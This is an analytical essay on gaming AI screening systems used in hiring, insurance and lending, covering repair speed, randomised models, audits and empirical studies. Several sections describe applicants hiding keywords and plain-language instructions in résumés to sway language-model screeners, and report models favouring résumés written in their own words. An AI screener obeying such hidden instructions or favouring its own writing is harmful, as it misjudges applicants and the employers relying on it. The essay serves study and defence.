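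Users of the same system can also watch for attacks together. Locasto, Sidiroglou and Keromytis, in *Software Self-Healing Using Collaborative Application Communities*, tried this with Apache, a widely used web server. Closely monitoring a whole program slows it greatly, so they had each computer monitor only some parts. When one computer detected a fault, it alerted the rest, which protected themselves against it. With 15,000 computers sharing the work, each ran about 6% slower, compared with about 73% slower when only 15 shared it.

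In screening, people would do much of the monitoring. A recruiter who finds hidden text in one résumé may delete the application and forget about it. If five employers report similar résumés to the same vendor, the vendor can see a pattern and check whether the trick works on its model. Institutions with different models could share reports too, but each would have to test the trick on its own system.

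### The race between cheating and repair

The harm from an exploit depends on how often people use it before someone fixes the model. If they use it at a steady rate, the expected number of successful uses is

*1/a + r × t*

where

- *a* is the chance that an institution catches and reports any one use;
- *r* is the number of uses per day across all institutions with that model;
- *t* is the number of days from the first report to the repair.

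The first term covers the time before anyone notices. If institutions catch 1% of uses, the exploit works about 100 times on average before the first report, however long that takes.

Suppose that 100 institutions each receive five submissions a day that use a working exploit. If they share a model and pool their reports, the first report comes within hours, after about 100 uses. The vendor then takes three days to repair the model, during which another 1,500 exploits get through, for a total of about 1,600.

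In the alternative scenario, each institution has its own model from a small vendor that needs 30 days to make a repair. Each exploit still works about 100 times before the first report, but at five uses a day, that takes 20 days. Another 150 uses follow before the repair, so each broken model is exploited 250 times. If cheats break all 100 models, the total is 25,000 uses, but if they break only five, it is 1,250, which is fewer than for the shared model.

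| Chance of catching each use | Days to repair the shared model | Days to repair each separate model | Uses of the shared exploit | Uses per broken separate model | Separate models cheats must break before sharing is better |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3 | 30 | 1,600 | 250 | 7 |
| 1% | 3 | 3 | 1,600 | 115 | 14 |
| 1% | 30 | 30 | 15,100 | 250 | 61 |
| 0.1% | 3 | 30 | 2,500 | 1,150 | 3 |

The speed of the central repair matters most. If the large vendor is as slow as the small ones (third row), sharing is worse unless cheats break at least 61 of the 100 separate models. How many they would break depends on how easily exploits transfer and how much effort a new search takes. The last row shows that pooled reports are most valuable when exploits are hard to spot. They may not help in triage, where nobody opens the low-ranked cases and *a* may be close to zero.

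The table probably makes the shared model look better than it should by ignoring the extra cheats that a shared model attracts. Use of an exploit also tends to grow as word spreads. If 100 people use it on the day of the first report and the number doubles daily, a repair that takes three days allows another 1,400 uses, and one that takes seven days allows another 25,400.

### A commercial classifier repaired in three days

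Cylance sold an antivirus product that used a neural network to tell harmful programs from harmless ones. In July 2019, researchers at Skylight Cyber announced that a simple change to a harmful file would usually get it past the product. CERT Coordination Center's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019) gives a success rate of about 85% in the researchers' tests and 50% in Cylance's own. Cylance learned of the weakness on 18 July, the day it became public, and released a fix on 21 July. Every copy that connected to its servers after that should have installed the fix automatically.

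Supporters of a shared model have this kind of central repair in mind. It took only three days, but it is less clear how much it fixed. Cylance added checks to the software that reads files, made the model less dependent on a few features and removed the features that were easiest to manipulate. The company considered the problem fully solved. The CERT Coordination Center, which publishes warnings about software flaws, thought the remaining features almost certainly left enough room for tampering, and it expected no easy solution to the underlying weakness. The speed of the repair matters much less if attackers need only another week to find a new way past the model.

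The Cylance case doesn't clearly favour variety either. CERT warned that the researchers' approach would probably reveal similar weaknesses in other security products that use machine learning. An attacker would have had to search each product separately, but customers of Cylance's competitors could not assume they were safe. Cylance's model was already an ensemble, and that had not prevented the problem. CERT advised customers to add other kinds of checks and not to depend on a single classifier, however quickly its vendor repairs it.

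### When the update is the problem

A vendor that can repair every customer's system at once can also break them all with one faulty update. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike released a routine update to help its software detect new kinds of attack on Windows computers, but an error in the update crashed the computers. According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), an automatic check that should have caught the error missed it because of a bug.

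CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. By then it had affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines, according to an estimate in Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024). But many of those devices belonged to businesses that run critical services. Recovery took much longer, and Microsoft published instructions for repairing machines by hand. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) reports that about 99% of its Windows installations were back online by 29 July, ten days after the update.

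Mac and Linux computers were unaffected, which supports the case for variety. Cautious customers could stay one or two versions behind on CrowdStrike's main software, but that setting didn't cover the rapid updates that caused the crash. CrowdStrike has since promised to release such updates in stages and to let customers decide when to install them. Both changes reduce the damage from a bad update but delay a good one. In the repair example above, two more days of delay would let through up to 1,000 more uses of the shared exploit.

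An outage at Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, more closely resembled the case of a shared gatekeeper. Cloudflare uses a machine learning model to score how likely each request is to come from a bot, and its customers use the scores to decide which bots to let in. A file listing the features the model considers goes out to the whole network every few minutes, because bot operators change tactics quickly. On 18 November 2025 the file was more than twice its normal size, and the software that loads it failed. Cloudflare (2025) called the outage its worst since 2019. Most traffic was flowing again after about three hours.

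Customers on an older version of Cloudflare's system saw no error message, but every request received a score of zero, so sites that blocked bots turned away large numbers of real visitors. A shared screening model could fail in the same way and reject good applicants at hundreds of employers without giving any of them an obvious reason to suspect a fault.

Cloudflare now falls back on the last configuration that worked, where it can. A screening vendor could do the same, but if the faulty update was meant to fix an exploit, reverting it would make the exploit work again.

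### Repairs that don't reach everyone

The argument for central repair holds only if the vendor can change every copy of the model. It can't if institutions have downloaded an open-weight model, one that the developer has published for anyone to run. The developer can release a better version but can't recall or alter the old copies. An institution that has retrained its copy must repeat that work on the new version, and until it does, cheats can study the old one as closely as they like on their own computers. Open weights do protect institutions from a bad update, since nobody can force one on them. But they combine the main weakness of monoculture, a shared flaw, with the main weakness of polyculture, the need for every institution to arrange its own repair.

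Some institutions that use a vendor's hosted model choose to stay on an old version, and they may have good reasons. A bank that has spent months checking that a model treats borrowers fairly won't want it to change overnight, and an employer may want to judge all job applicants by the same standard. Suppose that 30 of the 100 institutions in the repair example stay on the old version for 90 days after the repair. At five uses a day each, they let through another 13,500, more than eight times the original total of 1,600. Announcing the repair may also tell cheats which weakness to look for in the old version.

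Sometimes the weakness is in the screening product rather than the model. The product first turns a résumé or claim form into plain text, and this step can pass on words that no human reader would see. The text that reaches the foundation model may no longer show which words were visible. The model's developer can train it to resist instruction injection, but not to reject a data injection that looks the same as a genuine list of skills. Only the product's vendor can check the extracted text against the visible page.

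Cylance could repair both its file-reading software and its model because it controlled both. In screening, different companies often control the software and the model. If ten vendors use the same foundation model and all handle documents badly, each vendor has to repair its own product, even though a single exploit may work on all ten.

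## The case for making screening partly random

An institution that can't repair its model quickly can still make a known exploit less reliable by choosing at random which model evaluates each application, drawing lots among applicants with similar scores, or picking random cases for a person to check. The argument for doing so began as a complaint on behalf of honest people whom the same model rejects everywhere, and much of it is unrelated to cheating.

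### Arbitrary rules applied at scale

In 2022 the philosopher Kathleen Creel and the legal scholar Deborah Hellman asked whether an employer wrongs applicants by rejecting them for an arbitrary reason, such as not wearing purple shoelaces. They thought it foolish for one manager to use such a rule, but not in itself a wrong, since the manager doesn't owe it to applicants to hire well. (Hiring by race or sex is wrong for other reasons.) Applicants rejected over their shoelaces can apply elsewhere.

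If thousands of employers use the same model, however, its arbitrary rules apply to an applicant at every one of them. A model can learn such a rule by accident. If the few graduates of one small college in a lender's training data happened to default, the model may give a lower score to everyone who went there. Creel and Hellman objected to the scale of the exclusion, not to its arbitrariness. In their view, even a sensible rule needs a stronger justification once it shuts a person out of most of a market.

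*Algorithmic Pluralism* (Jain, Suriyakumar et al., 2024) reaches a similar view using the legal scholar Joseph Fishkin's theory of bottlenecks, the narrow points that people must pass through to reach an opportunity. A bottleneck is severe if it affects many people and opportunities and if failing to pass it rules a person out completely. A screening model that most employers use as a first filter meets both conditions, even if its criteria are fair.

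Creel and Hellman wanted to break up dominant vendors but doubted that this would be enough, because rival vendors often train on the same data. So they also proposed choosing at random among several good models. Equally accurate models often misjudge different people. Say 1,000 people apply to the same employers and ten are well qualified. One model selects all ten except Juan, and another selects all ten except Alice. If every employer uses the first model, Juan never gets an interview. If each employer picks one of the two at random for each application, Juan and Alice both pass the screening at about half of the employers, and no employer loses accuracy.

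### Whether unequal merit calls for a lottery

Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024), in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, went further and proposed lotteries among the applicants themselves. They built on the philosopher John Broome's idea of a claim, which a person has when fairness requires that they get something. If two patients have equal claims to one kidney, fairness gives them equal chances. Broome thought it implausible that a patient whose claim was only slightly weaker should have no chance at all. He therefore favoured a weighted lottery, in which

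*chance of winning the next draw = own claim ÷ sum of the claims of everyone still in the draw*

Patients with claims of 0.51 and 0.49 would have chances of 51% and 49%.

Hedden and Raghavan are not persuaded, because job applicants differ in merit and fairness may require that the job go to the best of them. They point out that Broome gave no argument for holding a lottery when claims are unequal, beyond finding it plausible. They add that a fixed ranking could come closer to the right chances than a random process does. If two people ought to have chances of 90% and 10%, giving the job to the first comes closer to those chances than tossing a coin. Randomness also leaves the number of jobs unchanged, so it affects who misses out but not how many people do.

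The best reply is that nobody knows applicants' merit precisely enough to rank them all. A screening score is an estimate based on how other people with similar records turned out. In one census dataset that Jain and colleagues cite, 95% of people had recorded characteristics that appeared among both high and low earners. If the right chances for two applicants are 51% and 49%, a coin toss is much closer to those chances than always choosing the same applicant, even by Hedden and Raghavan's own comparison. An employer that draws lots may therefore lose less accuracy than it seems to, or none.

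This reply works for applicants whom the evidence can't separate. It doesn't justify giving every weak applicant a small chance at every job. Another philosopher, Brad Hooker, had objected to Broome on roughly those grounds, arguing that it would be very unfair if a patient with a 1% chance of surviving won the kidney over one with a 99% chance. Jain and colleagues therefore suggest a partial lottery. An employer with 200 applicants and 50 interview slots might interview the top 25 applicants and fill the other 25 slots by a weighted draw among the next 50.

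A test of this design used Swiss records from 2003 and aimed to offer help to people who would otherwise stay unemployed for at least a year. When the places went to the people a model scored highest, about 63% of them went to people in that group, and the partial lottery lowered accuracy by only 0.8%. In a separate simulation with three or more decision-makers, the share of people whom everyone rejected fell by more than 20% with a 2% loss of accuracy.

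Jain and colleagues would not randomise criminal verdicts, because a court has to judge each defendant on the facts and not in comparison with others. The same reasoning seems to apply to valid insurance claims, which an insurer must pay however many other people claim, so a lottery is much better suited to choosing whom to interview than to deciding which claims to pay.

### Chance near the cutoff

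A method that spreads rejections more fairly doesn't necessarily discourage cheating. The partial lottery gives weak protection because it leaves only the cases near the cutoff to chance. In the example with 200 applicants, those in the draw have a one in two chance on average. Suppose an applicant who would honestly have ranked 120th cheats. A trick that lifts them to 40th would guarantee an interview without the lottery, but with it gives them about a one in two chance. A trick that lifts them to 10th still guarantees an interview, and hidden instructions that call the applicant outstanding may well lift them that far.

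Drawing lots could even encourage gaming, because an honest applicant in 40th place, who used to be sure of an interview, now has a reason to look for a few more points. The case for this design therefore rests on fairness.

### A model drawn at random for each case

If an exploit beats only one of an institution's four models and the institution picks a model at random with equal odds, a single try succeeds 25% of the time. The fraudster in the earlier example, whose exploit works 60% of the time on its target model and 10% of the time on others, makes $18,000 if all 100 insurers use the target model. If each insurer instead picks at random from four models, including the target, the average success rate falls to 22.5% and the fraudster loses $750.

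The result would be the same on average if each insurer stuck to one model, with a quarter of the insurers using each. But a fraudster could then find out which insurers used the target model and file only with those. Random draws prevent this and also spread the losses, since the exploit works some of the time at every insurer. Copycats, who don't pay the $10,000 search cost, still make $9,250 under either arrangement.

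Geary and Gouk (2025), in *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers*, worked out when choosing a model at random helps. They assume the institution publishes its models and the probability of using each, so applicants know everything except which model will be used on their application. They proved that the best randomised rule is never worse than the best fixed rule, because a fixed rule is a randomised rule that always picks the same model.

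The guarantee covers only the best possible mix. An equal mix of two particular models beats the best fixed model only if the errors it prevents outweigh the errors it adds by including weaker models. In a test on credit card fraud data, the mix prevented errors totaling 0.33 and added errors totaling 0.07, summed over both models. Accuracy rose by half the difference, or 0.13.

Choosing the screening model at random reduces gaming by lowering the expected gain from learning to beat any one model. Suppose success is worth $500 to an applicant and the institution picks one of two models with equal odds. A method that gets past only one of them is then worth $250 on average.

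- **Dilution.** An applicant can fool either model for $100 or both for $400. Fooling both costs another $300 and is worth only another $250, so the applicant fools one and gets through half the time instead of every time.
- **Deterrence.** Fooling either model costs $300, and fooling both costs more than $500. The applicant would have paid $300 to beat a single known model but won't pay it for a half chance, and so doesn't cheat at all.
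- **Settling.** One model accepts the honest application and the other rejects it. The applicant already has a half chance, and making it a certainty would cost $300 for a benefit of $250, so they leave the application alone.

In one constructed example, dilution cut the error rate from 61% to 50%. In another, deterrence cut it from 43% to 34%.

The three effects also reach qualified people. Someone who deserves to pass may settle for a 50% chance when a fixed model would have accepted them. Mixing therefore helps only if most of the people it affects are unqualified and a second exploit takes a good deal more effort than the first. If one trick fools both models, it works whichever model the institution draws. Similarly, using different fixed models at different institutions doesn't protect against a trick that fools them all.

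Geary and Gouk tested pairs of decision trees, simple models that sort cases through a series of yes-or-no questions, on data about card fraud, consumer credit and house prices. The best pairs beat the best single tree by up to 0.13, 0.08 and 0.15 in accuracy, respectively, but only when gaming was moderately hard. When gaming was very hard nobody tried it, and when it was very easy everyone fooled both trees. AI is making exploits easier to find and use, which may push screening towards the second situation.

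Adding a third or fourth tree helped little. Accuracy rose modestly on the card fraud data and sometimes fell on the other two datasets. This is surprising, because using four models should halve an attacker's success rate compared with two. A change that fools two accurate trees may tend to fool the next one too. Geary and Gouk studied only mixes with equal odds, and their trees and data involved no free text, so the result may not hold for language models.

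### Limits on retries

Randomness protects much less well against someone who can try again. If each try is screened by a model drawn at random from four, and the attack beats only one of them, the chance that at least one of eight tries succeeds is 1 − 0.75^8, or 90%. Adding models lowers the chance of success on each try, but an attacker can offset much of that by trying more times.

| Independent tries | Chance of at least one success with 2 models | With 4 models | With 10 models |
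|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 25% | 10% |
| 2 | 75% | 44% | 19% |
| 4 | 94% | 68% | 34% |
| 8 | 99.6% | 90% | 57% |
| 16 | over 99.9% | 99% | 81% |

The table assumes that the exploit always beats one model and never beats the others. A fraudster who wants as many successes as possible still does badly against four models, averaging two in eight tries, but someone who needs only one interview will very likely get one.

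*Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) studies the same problem in image recognition. It calls the problem the "nag factor", after children who keep asking until a parent gives in. If a randomised model classifies an image correctly with probability *p* each time, it gets all of *N* attempts right with probability *p^N*. A model that is right 95% of the time has a 60% chance of withstanding ten attempts and an 8% chance of withstanding fifty. A fixed model gives the same answer every time, so repeating the attack gains nothing.

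Lucas and colleagues then took three published defences that relied on random noise and made each one use the same noise every time. Two of them worked about as well as before, which suggests that their strength came from cleaning up the image or averaging many readings of it, not from chance. The third resisted 88% of attacks with random noise, 67% with one fixed pattern, and 83% when it alternated between two patterns. Those attackers knew how the models worked, unlike most job applicants, but repeating an attack gives an advantage even without that knowledge.

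A screening vendor can remove the benefit of retrying by randomly assigning each applicant one model and using it every time they apply. The vendor then has to recognise applicants who return with a new name or email address. Insurers and banks already check identities, but employers usually don't at the screening stage.

Keeping the same draw also conflicts with the fairness argument. If a vendor assigns an honest applicant one model for all its customers and that model misjudges the applicant, every customer will reject them, which is the exclusion Creel and Hellman wanted to prevent. Each employer could instead make its own draw and keep it for repeat applications. That would protect honest applicants, but a cheat who applied to eight employers would still have a 90% chance of getting past at least one.

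### Random human audits

An audit can punish a cheat as well as stop the attempt. Suppose a successful exploit gains $500, and a cheat whom an auditor catches loses the $500 and pays a penalty of $5,000. If the institution audits a share *a* of cases and an audit always detects the cheat, the expected profit is

*(1 − a) × 500 − a × 5,000*

The profit is zero when *a* is 500 ÷ 5,500, so auditing just over 9% of cases removes it. If auditors detect only half the cheats they examine, the institution has to audit just over 18%.

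Choosing those cases at random is often better than choosing the ones that look worst. *Incentivizing Truthfulness Through Audits in Strategic Classification* (Estornell, Das and Vorobeychik, 2020) studies agencies that score people partly on information those people supply. If everyone above a cutoff gets the benefit, the best policy gives everyone who could have passed by lying the same chance of being audited. If the agency checked some kinds of lie less often, those lies would become the most attractive. The agency can skip people who would have passed anyway, and it should always audit a report that can't be true. If places are limited, the paper shows only that a similar policy comes close to the best.

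In triage, random audits can also uncover exploits among the low-ranked claims that investigators would otherwise never open.

Audits can push people towards real improvement too. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (Ebrahimi and Franceschetti, 2026) gives the example of a loan applicant who can earn a credential at a cost of 0.6 units or fake a statement of assets at a cost of 0.2. Getting caught costs a further 2 units. If the lender audits 5% of statements, the expected cost of faking is 0.3, so the applicant fakes. If the lender audits 40%, the expected cost rises to 1.0, and the applicant earns the credential instead.

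A cheat cares only about the audit rate multiplied by what they lose if caught, so an institution can save money by auditing less and punishing more. The balance between audits and punishment also matters to honest people, because auditors sometimes accuse the wrong person. The table assumes that there are 10,000 honest applicants, that a cheat gains $500, and that auditors wrongly accuse 2% of the honest people they examine.

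| Penalty | Audit rate that removes the profit | Honest people audited | Honest people wrongly accused | Total penalties they pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $500 | 50% | 5,000 | 100 | $50,000 |
| $5,000 | 9.1% | 909 | 18 | $91,000 |
| $50,000 | 1.0% | 99 | 2 | $99,000 |

Ebrahimi and Franceschetti conclude that a firm that doesn't bear the harm of false accusations will choose heavy penalties and few audits. Society would do better with lighter penalties and more audits, provided the harm to an innocent person grows faster than the penalty does. They also find that the best audit rate is the lowest one that deters cheating. Auditing more than that deters no one else and puts more honest people at risk of false accusation. If audits become frequent enough, qualified people stop applying.

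The 9% figure depends on a penalty that many gatekeepers can't impose. An insurer can refuse the claim, cancel the policy or go to the police. An employer who finds hidden text in a résumé can usually only reject it. With no penalty and a cost of $20 per attempt, the employer would have to audit more than 96% of résumés to make cheating for a $500 gain unprofitable. A vendor could threaten to ban cheaters from jobs with all its customers, but each false accusation would then shut an innocent person out of a large part of the job market.

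Drawing models at random can reduce the number of audits, as long as auditors also check rejected submissions. If an exploit beats one of four models, its expected gain before any audit is $125, and auditing 2.4% of all submissions makes it unprofitable. If auditors check only accepted submissions, the required rate stays at 9%, because every cheat they could catch has already passed screening.

### Randomness compared with secrecy

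Many institutions try to prevent gaming by hiding how their model works. This can work for a while, but applicants can learn about the model by comparing results. Geary and Gouk simulated applicants who pooled reports of past decisions, 5% of them false. At first, hiding one fixed tree worked at least as well as announcing a random mix, and on two of the three datasets it worked much better. On the card fraud data, the hidden tree lost this advantage within 100 reports, by which time the applicants had largely worked out which tree it was.

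Applicants can also learn from reports of past decisions which models are in a random mix, but not which one will screen them. The random mixes kept most of their benefit even when applicants knew everything about them except the result of the draw. An institution that randomises can therefore be much more open about its rules.

Secrecy may even increase the number of mistakes. In *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?*, Shao, Xie and Yang (2025) modelled people who can't see the current rule and respond to an average of past rules, with more weight on recent ones. These people sometimes alter their applications even when they gain nothing by it, which leaves the decision-maker with worse evidence. The decision-maker can then make several times as many mistakes as under an open rule. One of the multipliers in the paper is 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the weight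 of each rule relative to the next one. If γ is 0.9, the multiplier is 10. This is a worst-case result, and the increase may be far smaller with real applicants.

*Fundamental Bounds on Online Strategic Classification* (2023) seems to conflict with Geary and Gouk's advice to keep the draw hidden. It finds that a decision-maker who learns from one case after another can do better by revealing the randomly chosen rule before people respond to it. If the draw stays hidden, the excess of mistakes over those of the best fixed rule can keep growing in proportion to the number of cases, but it can grow more slowly if the decision-maker reveals the draw.

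Hutton, Melrod and Shao (2026), in *On Randomized Algorithms in Online Strategic Classification*, found limits to what randomness can do even then. They looked at situations in which some available rule would make no mistakes at all, despite gaming. Randomness can reduce the number of mistakes early on, but the advantage largely disappears once the number of cases exceeds roughly

*d × Δ²*

where *d* measures how varied the possible rules are and Δ is the largest number of other profiles that any one person could adopt. If *d* is 5 and Δ is 10, that happens after about 500 cases. When no rule is perfect, Hutton and colleagues showed that a randomised learner can do about as well against gaming as learners do without it.

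These results assume that the decision-maker finds out after each case whether the person deserved to pass, but an employer never learns how the people it rejected would have done. Employers also have a practical reason to hide the draw. If exploits for all four models are in circulation, a cheat who knows which model comes next can choose the matching exploit and raise the success rate from 25% to 100%. An employer can publish its list of models and the odds, but it should keep each draw secret until the application is submitted.

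### What honest applicants and institutions pay

When an institution chooses models at random, two people with identical applications can get different results. Geary and Gouk acknowledge that this is unfair, but note that a fixed model that resists gaming often does so by setting stricter requirements for everyone, which leads it to reject some qualified people who can't or won't game it. Jain and colleagues don't accept the inconsistency of human recruiters as a substitute for a planned lottery, because human biases tend to fall repeatedly on the same groups.

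Appeals become harder, because a rejected applicant may learn that another model in the mix would have accepted them, and the employer can only explain that the model was chosen at random. The employer should at least record which model it used, so that an applicant whose file contained an error can have the corrected file screened by the same model. An appeal that draws again from all the models would give another chance to honest applicants and cheats alike. If a cheat can fool one of four models, one such appeal raises their chance of passing from 25% to 44%.

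Accuracy falls if the additional models are worse than the first. If four models are right 90%, 88%, 86% and 84% of the time on honest applications, choosing among them with equal odds gives 87% accuracy, three percentage points below the best model. The employer then has to prevent enough gaming to make up the difference. On the consumer credit data, Geary and Gouk found that the mix did worse than the best single tree over a range of gaming costs. The institution also has to test and repair every model in the mix, so it loses some of the savings from sharing one.

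Applicants also have to trust that the draw is fair. An employer could reject people for a bad reason and blame chance, and no individual applicant could prove otherwise. Geary and Gouk suggest that outsiders may need to audit the draws, or that institutions may need a source of random numbers that anyone can check.

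## What job screening shows about the response of applicants

The case for model diversity assumes that people cheat more when one trick works at many employers. For that to happen, applicants would have to notice that employers share a screening model, or at least act as if they had. Several large studies of hiring bear on whether applicants do this, although none was designed to test it.

### What the clients of one vendor shared

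Pymetrics sold employers a screening test made up of short online games. One game, in which applicants pop balloons, is meant to reveal how readily they take risks. Bommasani and colleagues obtained the company's records for December 2018 to December 2022, covering 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people to 156 employers. Pymetrics had no right to change or veto what the researchers published.

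For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish the game results of at least 50 current employees from those of random people in its database. The model gave each applicant a score from 0 to 1, and pymetrics recommended those who scored above 0.5, on average about 58% of applicants. A typical position drew 2,400 applications, so an employer was unlikely to look at applicants who weren't recommended.

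Although the employers were clients of a single vendor, only 42 of the 555 models in the records were used by more than one of them. The true number may be higher, because the same model can appear under several identifiers, but very few people applied to two employers that used the same model. The employers did share the test. Twelve of its games were the same for every position, and pymetrics reused each person's results for any application in the next 330 days.

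Even with mostly different models, rejections tended to fall on the same people. Of those who applied to four positions, 10% got no recommendation, as did 4% of those who applied to ten. If every position had independently turned down 42% of its applicants, the figures would be roughly 3% and 0.02%. Bommasani and colleagues made a similar comparison using an earlier experiment, in which economists sent 83,000 made-up applications to 108 large US companies. The rejections in that experiment closely matched what independent decisions would produce.

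The records contain no independent measure of ability, so some of the people whom every model rejected may have been poor candidates. But in a simulation that ran 939 applicants through 495 of the models, even the least successful person got recommendations from 52. When the simulated applicants applied only for positions similar to those they had really applied for, they needed about 25 applications for a 99.9% chance of at least one recommendation, compared with ten if the decisions had been independent.

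### What a reusable result is worth to a cheat

Suppose someone cheats on the games and raises their chance of a recommendation from 58% to 80%. If they apply for one job, they gain an average of 0.22 recommendations. If the vendor reuses the result for five applications, they gain an average of 1.1, and each application after the first takes almost no extra effort.

The scoring also involves no chance, so a cheat who passes a model at one company is certain to pass it at any other company that uses it. But a failed result lasts just as long, 330 days, so the cheat can't keep trying until something works, as they could if the vendor drew a new model at random for each try.

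Passing one model doesn't guarantee passing the next, because each compares applicants with a different group of employees. Someone who imitates a cautious accountant might do badly when they apply for a sales job.

Most applicants could not have benefited from having their result count at 156 employers, because applicants submitted only 1.24 applications each on average and only about 15% submitted more than one. Employers' use of the same games may still have made cheating easier for those who applied once, because people who had already played the games for another employer could tell them what to expect.

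In an interview published as Smith's *Q&A* (2026), Sarah Bana, one of the researchers, advised job seekers to apply widely. She pointed out that more applications through identical systems bring no new evaluations. She also thought that job seekers would probably learn more about employers' screening systems than researchers do, because they go through so many of them. Someone trying to cheat these systems could learn about them in the same way.

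The researchers didn't look for cheating at the games, so we don't know whether anyone cheated. The data end in 2022, before screening by language models became common, and applicants can't hide text in a test based on games. The study is good evidence of how far one vendor can link the decisions of many employers, but it can't show how applicants respond.

### Hidden text in 196,682 résumés

Zhang and colleagues looked for cheating in two sets of résumés from the recruiting company hireEZ. The larger set has 113,405 résumés from several applicant-tracking systems, which employers use to manage applications, and covers July 2019 to December 2025. The other has 83,277 résumés from hireEZ's own matching product and covers July 2024 to November 2025.

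Their main detector first uses simple rules to pick out text that software can extract from the file but a person would not see on the page. A language model then classifies that text as hidden on purpose or left there accidentally by the document software. Checking all the résumés this way costs about $20. A second detector, which uses a model to compare the page images with the extracted text and find the differences, would have cost about $2,680.

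The main detector flagged 2,030 résumés, or about 1%. To find out how reliable this was, the researchers ran both detectors on 62,029 résumés and checked some of the results by hand:

| Flagged by | Résumés | Checked by hand | Contained deliberate hidden text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both detectors | 517 | 100 | 100 |
| Main detector only | 276 | 100 | 60 |
| Second detector only | 85 | 85 | 41 |
| Neither | 61,151 | 100 | 0 |

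From these checks, they estimated that 86% of the main detector's flags were correct. The checks don't fully support their description of the 1% figure as a conservative lower bound. In this sample, the main detector raised about 110 false alarms and missed 41 cases that the second detector found, so based on these known errors, its count is slightly too high. Cases that both detectors missed could easily make the true number higher than that count. Finding no such cases in a sample of 100 is compatible with a rate of up to about 3%, which would mean more than twice as many missed cases as the detectors found.

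### The rise in 2024 and the fall in 2025

In the longer set, the share of résumés with hidden text stayed between 0.6% and 0.8% from 2019 to 2023. It rose to about 1.2% in 2024 and fell to 0.67% in the second half of 2025. In the set from hireEZ's product, the share fell from about 1.5% to 1.0% over 17 months. The number of doctored résumés in that product probably kept rising, because the total number of résumés grew faster than the share fell.

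The longer set averages fewer than 9,000 résumés per half-year, so a rate of 0.7% is about 60 flagged résumés and 1.2% is about 105. Chance alone is unlikely to explain that difference, but a change in which employers contributed résumés could.

Zhang and colleagues guess that publicity caused the rise. Prompt injection made the news in early 2023 because of incidents involving Microsoft's Bing chatbot, and OWASP, a foundation that publishes guidance on software security, later ranked it the top threat to applications built on language models. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the rate then fell because applicants realised that employers were looking for hidden text and might punish it, but they tested neither explanation.

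Applicants may also have switched to having a chatbot rewrite the visible text, which these detectors can't flag. In that case, gaming could have increased while the measured rate fell.

None of these explanations involves market concentration. Publicity would encourage people to try hidden text on any vendor's system, large or small.

### An old trick

Applicants were hiding keywords before employers began screening with language models. The résumés from 2019 already contained invisible lists of skills and experience. This kind of data injection accounts for over 90% of the hidden text in both sets of résumés and requires no knowledge of language models.

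Only the hidden instructions are clearly aimed at a language model. They appear in 9.5% of the flagged résumés in the recent set and 4.3% in the longer one. That comes to about 140 résumés, or one in 1,400 overall. The higher share in the recent set suggests such instructions are becoming more common.

All the instructions were in plain language, and about 60% combined several techniques. The researchers found none that a computer had tuned against a particular model. This is consistent with applicants expecting an AI to read their résumé but not knowing which one. They may be responding to automated screening in general, without knowing or caring how many employers share a model. Workers in technology and media, many of whom presumably know more about language models than most people, hid text only slightly more often than average.

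A defence that looks only for instructions would miss most of these cases. On a test set of 10,000 résumés, two general-purpose prompt-injection detectors caught 5% and 7% of the doctored ones. A third detector caught 87% but also flagged nearly all the unaltered résumés.

### Writing with the screener's own model

An applicant can also gain from a shared model without hiding anything. Language models tend to rate their own writing highly, so it may help to write a résumé with the same model the employer uses to screen it.

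Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, started with 2,245 human-written résumés from before AI writing tools became widespread. They had each language model write a new opening summary based on the rest of the résumé, then choose between its own summary and the human one, both unlabeled.

Most models usually chose their own summary over the human one. After the researchers adjusted for features of the writing such as length, vocabulary and tone, the larger models chose their own summary more often than the human one by 67 to 82 percentage points. GPT-4o had the 82-point gap, which means it chose its own summary 91 times in 100. Three of the models still usually chose their own summary when human judges thought the human one was better.

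Xu and colleagues then simulated hiring in 24 occupations. In each round, a model shortlisted four résumés out of ten. Five had summaries written by people, and the other five described the same candidates in the model's own words, so the two groups should have done equally well. The résumés with the model's summaries were 23% to 60% more likely to make the shortlist. The advantage was largest in fields such as sales and accounting and smallest in fields such as agriculture.

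Getting help with a résumé is lawful, and an applicant may benefit from using the same model as an employer without knowing it. The advantage grows when one model dominates. Suppose a person applies to 50 employers and has a 20% chance of making each shortlist, which rises to 28% where the employer screens with the model that wrote the résumé. The match adds an average of 0.4 shortlistings if 10% of the employers use that model, and 3.2 if 80% do. A dominant model is also easier to guess, because the applicant can choose the most popular one.

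Xu and colleagues warn that this could lead to "lock-in", in which the style of the dominant model gradually becomes the standard for applications. Applicants who use that model would then gain no advantage over one another, but people who write their own résumés would fall behind.

The example overstates the effect of dominance if any AI-written résumé does better than a human one. The simulation compared AI writing only with human writing, so applicants who used a different model may also have gained some of the 23% to 60%. When the models chose between AI-written summaries, DeepSeek-V3 favoured its own over those of two rivals by 12 and 15.5 points, after the same adjustment. Llama 3.3 showed little preference, and GPT-4o favoured DeepSeek's summaries over its own. Only the advantage over other AI-written résumés depends on matching the employer's model, and that advantage seems to be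 much smaller.

Two simple remedies reduced the models' preference for their own writing over human writing. Telling a model to ignore whether a person or an AI had written the résumé reduced this preference by 17% to 62%. Having it vote with two small models that had little or no such preference reduced it by 60% to 71%. The second result is less impressive than it looks, because two extra voters choosing at random would have halved the preference while making the panel a worse judge of résumés. The test did not measure how well the panel chose.

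### The same question with newer models

GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 are now old models. *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (Pagan, Ebling and colleagues, 2026) reports a related experiment with newer ones, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Eleven models wrote cover letters for 500 candidates, and nine of the eleven scored all the letters on a scale of 1 to 10. The experiment included no human-written letters, so the results show how much the choice of AI matters but not whether using AI helps.

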